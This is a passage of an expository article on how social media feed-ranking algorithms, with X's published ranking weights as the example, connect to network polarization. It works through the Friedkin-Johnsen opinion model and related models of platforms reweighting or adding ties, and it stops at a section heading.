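# How feed ranking shapes opinion across a network: models linking individual exposure to polarization

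## What a feed ranker works on and what polarization measures

Social media platforms hold far more posts than any one person could read, so companies such as Facebook, Reddit and X (formerly Twitter) use feed-ranking algorithms, also called timeline algorithms, to score candidate posts for each user and order that user's feed. Over the past decade critics have blamed these algorithms for polarization, the separation of a population into opposing camps with little middle ground. Researchers have tried to test this claim with mathematical models of how opinions spread, computer simulations and experiments on real users. All of these methods face the difficulty that a ranking algorithm works on one person's feed, while polarization describes a whole population. Even complete knowledge of how the feed works is not enough to determine what happens to the population.

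### How a post reaches a feed

X's "For You" feed is a convenient example because X publishes its code. According to the description released with the code on 15 May 2026 (X, 2026), when a user opens the feed, the system loads the list of accounts they follow and their recent engagement history (what they liked, replied to or shared). Two components then gather candidate posts. Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and Phoenix searches the whole platform for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. In Phoenix, one neural network turns the user's features and history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the search returns the posts whose numbers best match the user's. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this "two-tower" arrangement the standard design in the industry.

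Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts from blocked accounts and posts the user has already seen. For each post that remains, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) estimates how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, repost it, follow its author, mute the author, report it, and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the products:

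$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a c_a \, p_a(u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, and $a$ runs over the possible actions. $p_a(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $a$ on seeing the post, and $c_a$ is the weight on that action, positive for a like and negative for a block or a report. The posts with the highest scores go into the feed.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news item, that X added the working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of that release, the model makes about sixty predictions for each viewer and post. A predicted like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234, and each second of predicted viewing time adds 0.004.

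Suppose the model gives Ana a 10% chance of liking a certain post, a 2% chance of replying, a 0.5% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, and expects her to look at it for eight seconds. Multiplying each prediction by its weight gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, −0.023 and 0.032, so the post scores about 0.26 for Ana. If the predictions for Ben are the same except for a 10% chance of replying, the post scores about 0.66 for him. The weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and the sum contains no count of the likes or reports a post has already collected. Some users mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468.

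The system then lowers the score of each further post by the same author, to 62.5% for the second and 43.75% for the third. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, and it thins out posts that are too similar. It selects fifty posts from a few thousand candidates and shows thirty-five. The other fifteen are spares to replace posts that a visibility check removes after the ranking.

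Platforms often adjust the weights in their ranking formulas, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted about the formula that Twitter published in 2023. Mick, who follows each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, and the weight on a predicted "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The predictions change too. *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Musk said in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether a user finishes reading a post, which, like a reply, is something one user does with one post.

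### What the score refers to

Every quantity in the sum is specific to one viewer and one post. De Pasquale and colleagues write the general case as a function of a user, an item and a context such as time of day or device type. X also prevents the model from comparing candidate posts while it scores them. A post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the batch, so X can store and reuse it.

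Some inputs come from beyond the viewer. The model is trained on many users' past behaviour, and the adjustments use an author's follower count and whether the viewer and author follow each other. A filter that X wrote to handle Brazilian electoral law keeps certain posts out of recommendations during the 2026 elections. But none of this measures how opinions vary across the population. With the same trained model, viewer and candidate posts, the scores would be the same whether the rest of the country had converged on a compromise or split in two.

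X has responded to a platform-wide problem by changing one coefficient in the formula that scores a single post for a single viewer. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more "ragebait", posts that provoke anger, and that the reply predictor was the largest contributor. He said X had therefore given the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. The boost in the August code is smaller. When the post is original and the viewer and author follow each other, the code adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large.

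The whole process produces exposure, meaning the posts, and so the opinions, that appear in front of a user and how often. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, that exposure differs from preference, meaning what people like or click. Exposure can also differ from what people would choose on reflection. A Stanford-led study found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest, according to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

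Exposure also doesn't depend only on whom a user follows. A stranger whose posts rank first contributes far more to it than a followed account whose posts always rank fortieth. De Pasquale and colleagues note that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility because readers concentrate on the top of the list.

### Polarization and disagreement as numbers

To measure polarization, researchers represent the platform as a network in which each person is a node and a tie joins two people who follow, befriend or otherwise influence each other. The tie between persons $i$ and $j$ has a weight $w_{ij}$, which is larger where the influence is stronger. Each person $i$ also has an expressed opinion $z_i$, the opinion they show after influence from others. Its scale might run from −1 (firmly against a new tax, say) to 1 (firmly for it).

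Zhou, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling the Impact of Timeline Algorithms on Opinion Dynamics Using Low-rank Updates*, work with three indices that are common in this literature. The polarization index $P$ is the sum of everyone's squared distance from the average opinion $\bar z$:

$$P = \sum_i (z_i - \bar z)^2$$

It is zero when everybody agrees and grows as opinions spread out. Because it is a sum, it also grows with the number of people, so anyone comparing networks of different sizes has to divide by the head count first. The disagreement index $D$ looks only at people who share a tie. It takes the squared difference of opinion across each tie, multiplies it by the tie's weight and adds up the results:

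$$D = \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\,(z_i - z_j)^2$$

The disagreement-polarization index is their total, $I = P + D$.

A network of four people shows the difference between them. The people are in a row, the first two with opinion −1 and the last two with opinion 1, and each is tied to the next with weight 1. The average opinion is 0 and each person is at distance 1 from it, so $P = 4$. Only the middle tie joins people who differ, and they differ by 2, so $D = 4$ and $I = 8$. Cutting the middle tie lowers $D$ to 0 and $I$ to 4, while $P$ stays at 4 because nobody has changed their mind. The combined index improves because the two camps have lost contact. No index can show whether people's opinions would then change, since that depends on how people influence each other.

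### What the indices leave out

$P$ measures spread, which is only part of what people mean by polarization. Eight people have $P = 2$ if four stand at −0.5 and four at 0.5, but also if six stand at 0, one at −1 and one at 1. Wang and colleagues describe polarization as separate camps with limited middle ground, which fits the first group but not the second, a consensus with two dissenters.

A population can also be extreme without being polarized. If everyone in a country moves to 0.9 on the tax question, $P$ is zero. Segregation means that people's ties run mostly to others like themselves. It can arise without any change of opinion, as the cut in the four-person network showed, and it does not guarantee one-sided exposure. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) review the evidence on echo chambers in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* and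 conclude that users cluster with like-minded people but fairly often interact with people and ideas they disagree with.

An index for a single issue also misses how opinions on different issues line up. Suppose four people each hold an opinion of −1 or 1 on taxes and on immigration. If all four combinations occur, each person shares one view with each of two others. If instead two people are at 1 on both issues and two are at −1 on both, they form two blocs with no shared views. $P$ is 4 on each issue in both cases. Törnberg and colleagues report a similar pattern from survey research, in which opinions have become clustered and interlinked more than they have moved apart.

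The largest omission from $P$ and $D$ is affective polarization, which is dislike of the opposing political group rather than distance between opinions. Törnberg and colleagues describe an American electorate in which most voters' positions remain moderate, while partisans view each other more and more negatively and many say they would be unhappy if a relative married someone from the other party. Political scientists still disagree about whether positions have diverged at all, but the growth of hostility is much clearer. $P$ and $D$ would not register it because both are computed only from the opinions $z_i$ and the ties, and someone can hold a moderate view on every issue and still detest the other side. So a model in which a feed raises or lowers $P$ does not directly show whether the feed makes people angrier at each other, which is the effect that the word "ragebait" suggests.

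### From one feed to the whole network

For Zhou and colleagues, the central problem is that polarization and disagreement appear across the whole network, while timeline algorithms act on individual users. These algorithms rank content from the user's local neighbourhood, meaning the accounts the user follows or can reach in a few steps of the network. Phoenix searches posts from all over X, so the candidates are no longer limited to that neighbourhood. The objective is still local, because the search looks for posts that match one user and the ranking orders them by that user's expected reactions.

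The same change in one person's opinion can lower polarization in one population and raise it in another. Suppose a change to one user's feed moves her opinion from 0.4 to 0.2, in a population so large that she barely affects the average. If the average is 0, her contribution to $P$ falls from 0.16 to 0.04. If the average is 0.8, her contribution rises from 0.16 to 0.36. The direction depends on everyone else's opinions, which the ranker's score does not include. Similarly, whether $D$ rises or falls depends on the opinions of the people she has ties with.

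A platform could not simply add the missing term, because it logs clicks, replies and viewing time and would have to infer opinions from them. Researchers outside the companies have even less data. Before Zhou and colleagues released a network of more than 27,000 X users together with their opinions, the largest comparable public dataset had fewer than 550 people.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model is the usual tool for studying opinions on a network. In it, each person repeatedly averages their own fixed opinion with the opinions their contacts express. In the model's basic form, the ties are fixed friendships that no ranking algorithm touches. Later work let a platform add or delete a few ties, or redistribute weight across the entire network. Zhou and colleagues object that neither operation matches what a timeline algorithm does, and their model starts instead from the mix of topics in each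 user's timeline.

Two questions follow. How do millions of separate rankings, each computed for a single user, add up to a level of polarization and disagreement across the network? And if a platform wanted to lower $P$ or $D$, how could it turn that aim into a score for one post shown to one person?

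## How repeated local averaging produces a network-wide pattern

The basic Friedkin-Johnsen model shows how local influences add up across a network. In earlier models, such as Morris DeGroot's (1974), people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts, and in a connected network everyone ends up agreeing. *Social influence and opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) added a permanent pull towards each person's starting position, which made agreement one possible result among many. The model was proposed during a long dispute among sociologists, some of whom studied why people conform to their groups while others studied why groups stay divided. Friedkin and Johnsen argued that one process could produce either outcome.

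### Averaging, round by round

Each person has an innate opinion $s_i$, which they would hold without any social influence and which never changes. They also have an expressed opinion $z_i$, which they revise in every round:

$$z_i \leftarrow \frac{s_i + \sum_j w_{ij} z_j}{1 + \sum_j w_{ij}}$$

The innate opinion counts with weight 1, and each contact's expressed opinion counts with the weight of the tie.

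Four people are again in a row, with ties of weight 1 between neighbours, but their innate opinions are now −1, −1, 1 and 1. Everyone starts by expressing their innate opinion. In round one, the person at the left end averages their own −1 with their neighbour's −1 and stays at −1. The neighbour averages −1, −1 and 1, and moves to −0.33. In round two, the person at the end averages their innate −1 with the neighbour's −0.33 and moves to −0.67, though they have no tie to anyone in the other camp. Their opinion then swings back and forth by shrinking amounts (−0.78, −0.69) and settles at −0.71, while the neighbour settles at −0.43. The two people on the right mirror them at 0.43 and 0.71.

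The process settles because every round shrinks the largest error, meaning the largest gap between anyone's current opinion and their final one. The innate term is the same in both opinions, so it cancels, and a person's error after each round is the weighted sum of their contacts' previous errors divided by one plus the person's total tie weight. If the largest total tie weight in the network is $d$, the largest error falls to at most $d/(1+d)$ of its size in each round. In the row of four, $d$ is 2, so each round removes at least a third of the largest error. The process therefore ends at the same set of opinions wherever it starts.

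Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, gave the rule a second reading. The weighted average is exactly the opinion that minimises this cost to the person:

$$(z_i - s_i)^2 + \sum_j w_{ij}(z_i - z_j)^2$$

The first term is the discomfort of departing from one's own innate opinion, and the sum is the discomfort of differing from one's contacts. Once opinions settle, nobody can lower their own cost by moving. The group's total cost could still be lower, because a person who moves towards a contact also reduces that contact's discomfort, a benefit the rule leaves out. In a row of three people with innate opinions 0, 0.5 and 1, the settled opinions have a total cost of 3/8, while the lowest possible total is 1/3. Bindel and colleagues proved that this ratio of 9/8 is the worst case for any network whose ties all run both ways.

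### Why each opinion depends on the whole network

At the end of the process the rule holds exactly for everybody. Multiplying it out gives one equation per person:

$$(1 + \textstyle\sum_j w_{ij})\,z_i - \sum_j w_{ij} z_j = s_i$$

The Laplacian $L$ is the matrix with each person's total tie weight on the diagonal and minus the individual tie weights everywhere else, so all the equations together read $(I+L)z = s$. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and not the disagreement-polarization index. The solution is

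$$z = (I+L)^{-1}s$$

Each row of the inverse matrix lists how much weight every innate opinion in the network has in one person's expressed opinion, and the weights add up to 1. For the person at the left end of the row of four people, the rounded weights are 62% on their own innate opinion, 24% on their neighbour's, 10% on the third person's and 5% on the fourth person's.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, describe these weights in terms of a random walk. The walk starts at one person. At each person, it stops with probability one over one plus the number of their contacts, and otherwise steps to a randomly chosen contact. The probability that a walk from Ana stops at Ben is the weight of Ben's innate opinion in Ana's expressed opinion. Because the walk can follow any chain of ties, changing a tie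 between two people Ana doesn't know can change where her walk is likely to stop, and therefore her expressed opinion.

When ties run both ways, the weights that one person's innate opinion receives across the population also add up to 1, so averaging doesn't move the mean opinion. The network affects only how far people are from that mean and from each other, which $P$ and $D$ measure.

### The sum of polarization and disagreement

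Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, found that $P$ and $D$ combine into something very simple. First subtract the mean from all opinions, which changes neither index. Polarization is then the sum of the squared expressed opinions, $z^\top z$, and disagreement is $z^\top L z$. Adding them gives $z^\top(I+L)z$. Since $(I+L)z$ is just $s$,

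$$P + D = z^\top s = s^\top (I+L)^{-1} s$$

So the index is each person's innate opinion times their expressed opinion, summed over everyone. For the row of four, $P + D = 1.39 + 0.90 = 2.29$, and the products also add up to 2.29.

By the identity, cutting the middle tie raises the index when opinions can respond. When everybody's expressed opinion stayed at −1 or 1, the cut lowered the index from 8 to 4. If opinions can respond, the index before the cut is only 2.29, because contact has already drawn the camps together. After the cut, each pair returns to its innate opinion, so $D$ drops to zero, $P$ rises to 4, and the index rises to 4.

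Musco and colleagues show that, in general, adding a little weight to the tie between two people lowers $P+D$ at a rate equal to the squared difference between their expressed opinions. Extra contact therefore never raises the sum, and contact between people who disagree lowers it fastest. But extra contact can raise $D$ even when the sum falls. In their example, three people have innate opinions 0, 0 and 1, and there is room for one tie of weight 1. Connecting the two who agree leaves $D$ at 0 and $P$ at 0.67. Connecting one of them to the third person raises $D$ to 0.11 but lowers $P$ to 0.22.

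### Which differences survive

To see which differences of opinion last, we can split the innate opinions into patterns that averaging shrinks without changing their shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of the Laplacian $L$. Each is a list of numbers, one per person, that $L$ multiplies by a single number $k$, its eigenvalue. Any set of innate opinions is a sum of such patterns. Because $I+L$ multiplies a pattern by $1+k$, its inverse shrinks the pattern to $1/(1+k)$ of its innate size.

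If the population's opinions followed just one pattern, the eigenvalue $k$ would be $D$ divided by $P$, or how much people differ from their contacts relative to how much they differ from the population. A division into two camps with few ties between them has a small $k$, because nearly everyone's contacts agree with them, so it survives almost intact. A difference between people who talk to each other all the time has a large $k$ and fades.

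Suppose one camp of two people has innate opinions 0.9 and 0.5, and another has −0.5 and −0.9. The tie inside each camp has weight 2, and each person's ties to the other camp add up to 0.1, split evenly. The division between the camps has $k = 0.2$ and keeps 83% of its size, while the differences inside the camps have $k = 4.1$ and keep about 20%. The expressed opinions are therefore 0.62 and 0.54 in the first camp and −0.54 and −0.62 in the second. Averaging has drawn the four people into two blocs, so a survey of expressed opinions would overstate how closely the innate opinions of each camp's members agree.

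No user can work out $k$ from their own surroundings. For example, twelve people could form one ring, each with a tie to the person on either side, or two separate rings of six. In both cases, the accounts within two steps of anyone form the same chain of five people. But in the single ring every pattern of difference shrinks by at least a fifth ($k$ is 0.27 or more), while a difference between the two separate rings has $k = 0$ and never shrinks. A ranker that used only the ties within two steps of each user would have identical inputs in both cases.

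### Two camps with more or less contact

The simplest version of the two-camp network gives exact formulas. Four users have innate opinions 1, 1, −1 and −1, and each user's ties to the other camp have total weight $c$. By symmetry the first two express some opinion $z$ and the others express $-z$. Averaging with a campmate who holds the same opinion changes nothing, so the weight of ties inside the camps drops out and the rule gives

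$$z = \frac{1}{1+2c}, \qquad P = \frac{4}{(1+2c)^2}, \qquad D = \frac{8c}{(1+2c)^2}, \qquad P+D = \frac{4}{1+2c}$$

The eigenvalue here is $2c$. The table shows what happens as contact between the camps varies. The disagreement each user meets is $c(2z)^2$, the weight of their ties across the divide times the squared gap between the camps' opinions. The last column adds the discomfort of departing from their innate opinion, which gives Bindel and colleagues' cost.

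| Contact $c$ | Expressed opinions | $P$ | $D$ | $P+D$ | Disagreement each user meets | Cost to each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 3.33 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | ±0.17 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.97 |

Suppose contact between the camps falls from 0.5 to 0.1, perhaps because the feed favours agreeable posts. The gap between the camps widens from 1 to 1.67, so polarization, measured here as the square of that gap, rises from 1 to 2.78. The disagreement each user meets is the squared gap weighted by contact. It falls from 0.50 to 0.28 because contact has dropped to a fifth of its earlier level.

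The cut also lets users stay closer to their innate opinions, so their total discomfort falls by more than half. Anyone who judged the change by asking each user how comfortable they were would conclude that it had worked.

The rows for $c = 0.1$ and $c = 2.5$ have the same disagreement, both for the network and for each user, but $P$ is 25 times as large at $c = 0.1$. People can meet little disagreement because they rarely come across the other side or because the two sides have nearly merged. Disagreement peaks in between, at $c = 0.5$, where $k = 1$. A platform that measured only $D$ could not tell whether a fall from that peak meant that the sides had less contact or that their opinions had moved closer together.

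The result does not depend on there being only four users. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, worked out the case of two camps of $n$ people, with innate opinions 1 and −1, a tie of weight $p$ between any two campmates and a tie of weight $q$ between any two people from different camps:

$$P = \frac{2n}{(1+2nq)^2}$$

Each person's total contact with the other camp is $nq$, so this is the four-user formula with more people. The weight $p$ does not appear, which Chitra and Musco found surprising, since one might expect contact among like-minded people to affect polarization. They also proved that, with 97% probability, the formula holds up to constant factors in large random networks where $p$ and $q$ are the chances that a tie exists, if people have enough ties. With 100 people in each camp, polarization is 22 out of a possible 200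 if people average one contact in the other camp, and 1.7 if they average five.

### What averaging cannot produce

For networks where all ties run both ways, Chitra and Musco state a conservation law:

$$P + 2D + \sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2 = \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2$$

The right-hand side is the polarization of the innate opinions, which never changes. With $c = 0.5$ in the example above, the terms on the left are 1, 2 and 1. With $c = 0.1$ they are 2.78, 1.11 and 0.11. Both sets sum to 4. None of the terms can be negative, so expressed polarization can never exceed innate polarization. In this model, a feed can therefore keep people from moderating each other, for example by cutting ties, but it can at most restore the division that existed before anyone talked.

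The limit on $P$ depends on ties running both ways, and on a platform like X they often do not. Bindel and colleagues analyse one-way ties and give the example of a crowd with innate opinion 0 that follows one celebrity with innate opinion 1, who follows nobody. Everyone in the crowd moves to 0.5, and the total cost grows in proportion to the size of the crowd, although the celebrity could remove nearly all of it by moving to 0. If 100 people have innate opinion 0, and 50 of them follow a commentator at 1 while the other 50 follow a commentator at −1, innate polarization is 2, all of it from the commentators. Expressed polarization is 27, because the followers have split into two groups at 0.5 and −0.5.

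In this model, each follower's opinion is a weighted average of innate opinions. A neutral person can become partisan, but nobody's opinion can become more extreme than the most extreme innate opinion in the network. Explaining more extreme views requires a different assumption about how people respond to what they read, or innate opinions that change.

### Evidence from people

Most of the direct support comes from laboratory experiments. *Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) summarises one by Friedkin and Johnsen, in which 30 groups of four people each considered 15 dilemmas about risk. An opinion was the lowest level of confidence, from 0 to 1, at which a person would choose a risky, high-payoff option over a safer one. Participants distributed chips to show how much weight they had given to themselves and to each of the others. The researchers used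 these allocations as the tie weights, so they did not have to choose weights that made the model fit.

In *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017) count such results as experimental validation for small and medium-size groups, and they say many opinion models lack this validation. In *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, Friedkin and Bullo (2017) extended the work to questions with a correct answer. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on when groups settle on the truth. According to *Countering Election Sway* (2025), Friedkin and Bullo also stressed that no other model of this type has been tested in a sustained series of experiments with people.

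Four people discussing a dilemma all hear each other and know whose opinion is whose, whereas a user with hundreds of contacts sees posts from only a few of them. In *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention*, Thompson, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether averaging describes situations like the user's, using 15 datasets from laboratory games, the US Congress, social media and a prediction market. The data agree with the model in one respect, since the fitted influence in every dataset pulled people towards the opinions they encountered, at every size of disagreement that occurred.

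Other results count against averaging. On six of the eight datasets with several possible sources of influence, a model in which a person attends to one randomly chosen source at a time predicted new opinion changes better than a model in which the person responds to the average of all of them. The two models did about equally well on the other two. Prediction also improved on 13 of the 15 datasets when the model allowed people to ignore what they had encountered.

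Neither finding invalidates the equilibrium formula. If people move a fixed fraction of the way towards a random contact, and sometimes don't move at all, then over many encounters they still drift on average towards the mean of their contacts, but more slowly and with more noise. It matters more whether the fraction is fixed, so that someone twice as far away has twice the pull. When Thompson and colleagues allowed for attention, 9 of the 14 datasets on which they could compare proportional and non-proportional responses favoured the non-proportional one. If the fraction varies with distance, the matrix algebra no longer gives the exact outcome.

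The social media results were also weak. On data from the Russian network VKontakte, no model of influence did meaningfully better than assuming that opinions change at random, and on a set of annotated posts the best model did only slightly better. A third dataset, of commenters in discussion threads, showed a strong relationship, but the method measures how well contacts' opinions predict a change, which could also reflect people seeking out others like them. None of the fitted models includes an innate opinion, so the tests apply to the averaging in the Friedkin-Johnsen model but not to the pull back toward a person's starting opinion.

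The pull of a person's innate opinion is the hardest part to check. In the basic rule, that opinion has weight 1 however many contacts the person has, so it makes up half the total weight for someone with one contact and 1% for someone with 99. It seems doubtful that people with many contacts care so little about their own views. The more general version that Proskurnikov and Tempo describe gives each person their own susceptibility to influence, but researchers then have to estimate one more number per person.

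Nobody can observe innate opinions on a platform either. Chitra and Musco started with the expressed opinions of 548 Twitter users and 556 Reddit users, which came from software that scored the sentiment of their posts. They then ran the model backwards to estimate innate opinions, computing $s = (I+L)z$ and clipping the results to the range from −1 to 1. These estimates cannot be used to test the model, because the calculation assumes that it is true. Often the data on expressed opinions are only yes-or-no observations. In *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations*, Xing, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) developed a method to check whether the model, with given starting opinions and levels of stubbornness, could have produced a series of such observations. So far they have demonstrated it in numerical experiments.

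## What happens when a platform reweights or adds ties

The basic Friedkin-Johnsen model keeps ties fixed, but real platforms change them constantly by deciding how much people see of each other and suggesting new accounts to follow. Several groups of researchers have therefore added the platform to opinion models. In some of these models it shifts weight between existing ties, and in others it adds ties while users drop them. In most of them, polarization rises when camps lose contact, but whether the platform's suggestions cause that loss varies between models.

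### An administrator who adjusts the weights

In Chitra and Musco's model, the editor, which they call the "network administrator", takes turns with the users. First the users average until their opinions settle. The administrator then treats those opinions as given and changes the tie weights to make disagreement $D$ as small as possible, on the assumption that people engage more with content they agree with. The users average again on the new network, and the two steps repeat.

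Without limits the administrator would simply cut every tie, since a network with no ties has no disagreement. Chitra and Musco therefore keep each user's total tie weight constant, as if everyone went on spending the same amount of time on the platform. They also cap the total change:

$$\|W-\overline{W}\|_F \le \varepsilon\,\|\overline{W}\|_F$$

Here $\overline{W}$ is the original matrix of tie weights, $W$ is the new one, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because of the squaring, the share of weight the administrator can move for a given $\varepsilon$ depends on how the changes are spread. On a network like the paper's Reddit network, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allows the administrator to replace one tie in eight. The administrator could instead move almost half of all the weight by taking the same amount from every tie and spreading it thinly over the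 pairs who had none.

Neither side is trying to polarize anyone, but the model's conservation law shows why their moves push in that direction. The law can be regrouped as

$$(P+D) + \Big(D + \sum_i (z_i - s_i)^2\Big) = \sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2$$

The users' averaging minimizes the second bracket on the current network. The administrator lowers $D$ while opinions are held fixed, which also shrinks the second bracket. Since the right-hand side is constant, each time opinions settle, $P+D$ is at least as high as it was the time before.

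Chitra and Musco ran the process on their Reddit and Twitter networks. The Reddit users had posted in the politics forum, and a tie joins any two who had also posted in the same two other forums. The Twitter users had argued about the 2013 Delhi election. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, polarization was about 700 times its starting level on Reddit and about 60 times on Twitter. They summarize that changing 40% of the total weight raises polarization more than 40-fold.

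These multiples are so large partly because the starting level is so low. Expressed polarization can never exceed innate polarization in this model, so a 700-fold rise is possible only if averaging had already removed more than 99.8% of innate polarization. Averaging removes this much because the model gives each person's innate opinion a fixed weight of 1. The average person in the Reddit network has 32 ties, so their own view counts for about 3% of what they express. In the Twitter network, the average is 13 ties and the share is 7%, which may be why that network was more resilient. If real people hold on to their views more firmly than this, the starting level would be higher and the multiple much smaller, but the direction of the change would be the same.

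The administrator didn't always achieve its goal of reducing disagreement. On Reddit, disagreement rose as well for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.7. The administrator chooses the best weights for people's current opinions, but those opinions then move further apart in response. The same thing happens in the two-camp network, where cutting contact from 2.5 to 0.5 raises $D$ from 0.56 to 1.

### Fragile consensus

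Chitra and Musco used the stochastic block model, a standard model of random networks with communities, to test whether such sensitivity is specific to two datasets. The model divides people into groups and connects each pair with probability $p$ if they are in the same group and a lower probability $q$ if they are not. Chitra and Musco's two-camp formula covers the case of two groups with opposite innate opinions, and it depends on contact between the groups but not within them.

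In the earlier example, camps of 100 people with five outside contacts each had a polarization of 1.7, which looks like near-agreement. Suppose each person also has about 30 contacts in their own camp. If everyone loses one outside contact, polarization rises to 2.5. If everyone loses four, it rises to 22, even though each person keeps about 31 of their 35 ties. Replacing the lost ties with new contacts in the same camp doesn't lower polarization.

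Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus". Deleting some of the ties between the camps at random produces another block network with a smaller $q$, so nobody has to target those ties individually. The same formula implies that the first outside contact per person removes most of the polarization. Both conclusions depend on proportional averaging, which makes the rare contact across the divide the most influential one.

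Chitra and Musco's remedy is to add a penalty to the administrator's goal, so that it minimises

$$D + \gamma\,\|W\|_F^2$$

The penalty is smallest when weight is spread evenly. For example, ten ties of weight 1 add 10 to the sum of squares, while two ties of weight 5 add 50. With $\gamma = 0.2$, polarization rose by at most 4% at any value of $\varepsilon$, and disagreement rose by at most 5%. Without the penalty, polarization rose by over 4,000%.

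The penalty works so well because the network starts near consensus. Without it, the administrator gains by moving weight towards the most agreeable pairs, however slight the differences, and continues until it reaches the cap. With the penalty, other things being equal, a tie between two people whose opinions are 0.1 apart ends up only 0.0125 lighter than a tie between two people who agree completely. Most gaps near consensus are that small, so the administrator barely changes the weights and the network never starts to separate. In a network that had already split, the gaps would be much larger and the same penalty would restrain the administrator less.

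### Dropping ties and adding friends of friends

Users also change the network by unfollowing people. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco, 2021) models this together with the platform's recommendations. Opinions follow the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with innate opinions drawn at random between −1 and 1. In each step, 10% of the ties disappear and the same number of new ones appear. The chance that a tie disappears is proportional to the gap between the two people's expressed opinions, which represents confirmation bias. Each new tie joins a random person to a random friend of a friend, which represents link recommendation. In most runs, 5% of the ties are fixed to represent family and colleagues whom people don't drop.

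Bhalla and colleagues tested friend-of-friend suggestions and deletion by disagreement separately, replacing the other rule with a random choice each time. With friend-of-friend suggestions and random deletion, polarization stayed essentially flat. With deletion by disagreement and random new ties, it rose very slowly. With both rules together it rose steeply, on random networks and on networks taken from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. They had expected confirmation bias alone to be enough.

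In the runs with both rules, opinions first gather near zero, because averaging in a well-mixed network hides innate differences. They then split into clusters on either side of zero. If no ties are fixed, the network eventually breaks into separate pieces in which people express almost exactly their innate opinions, so polarization nears its maximum and disagreement falls almost to zero. With 5% of ties fixed, the network stays at the cluster stage, and polarization and disagreement both remain high.

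Part of the explanation is a formula for the effect of a single tie, which sharpens the result about small changes in weight from Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis. If two people's expressed opinions differ by $\delta$, then

$$\text{adding a tie: } -\frac{\delta^2}{1+r} \qquad\qquad \text{deleting a tie: } +\frac{\delta^2}{1-r}$$

are the changes in $P+D$. The number $r$, which electrical engineers would recognise as a resistance, is small when many short paths connect the two people through the network and larger when few do. In the row of four people, the middle tie has $\delta = 0.86$ and $r = 0.57$, so deleting it should raise the index by 1.71. That is exactly the rise from 2.29 to 4 found earlier.

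When a platform replaces one tie with another, the deletion raises $P+D$ and the addition lowers it. Bhalla and colleagues proved that the swap always raises $P+D$ overall if the opinion gap across the dropped tie is more than about 1.3 times the gap across the new one. In a well-connected network, almost any amount by which the first gap exceeds the second is enough.

Musco, Lechowicz and Bhalla (2023) acknowledge in *Theoretical Models for Opinion Polarization via Local Edge Dynamics* that the swap result doesn't explain why friend-of-friend suggestions matter so much, because random new ties should also be more agreeable than the ones people drop. The result also concerns $P+D$, not $P$ itself. The effect is easier to explain by treating the evolving network as a block model and following the density of ties between people with positive and negative opinions. This approximation closely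 tracked the simulated polarization. Random new ties connect the two sides about half the time, so they keep replacing the cross-side ties that deletions remove. Once the sides have begun to separate, a friend of a friend is usually on one's own side, so friend-of-friend suggestions rarely replace the lost ties.

The combination has little effect in dense networks, an exception that supports this reading. Nearly everyone in such a network is within two steps of everyone else, so a friend of a friend is effectively a random person. In a network of 1,000 people, this happens at around 32 contacts each. This exception is unlikely to matter on a large platform, where someone with 200 contacts who have 200 contacts each can reach at most 40,000 people in two steps.

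Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether their rules produce realistic networks. They chose the share of fixed ties (25%) that best reproduced how often two contacts of the same person are also tied to each other in the Twitter data. The distribution of contacts per person, which they hadn't tuned, also moved closer to the real pattern, in which a few people have very many. This is some evidence that the rules describe how networks grow, but we can learn little about opinions from these runs because the innate opinions were random numbers.

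### Suggestions that only add

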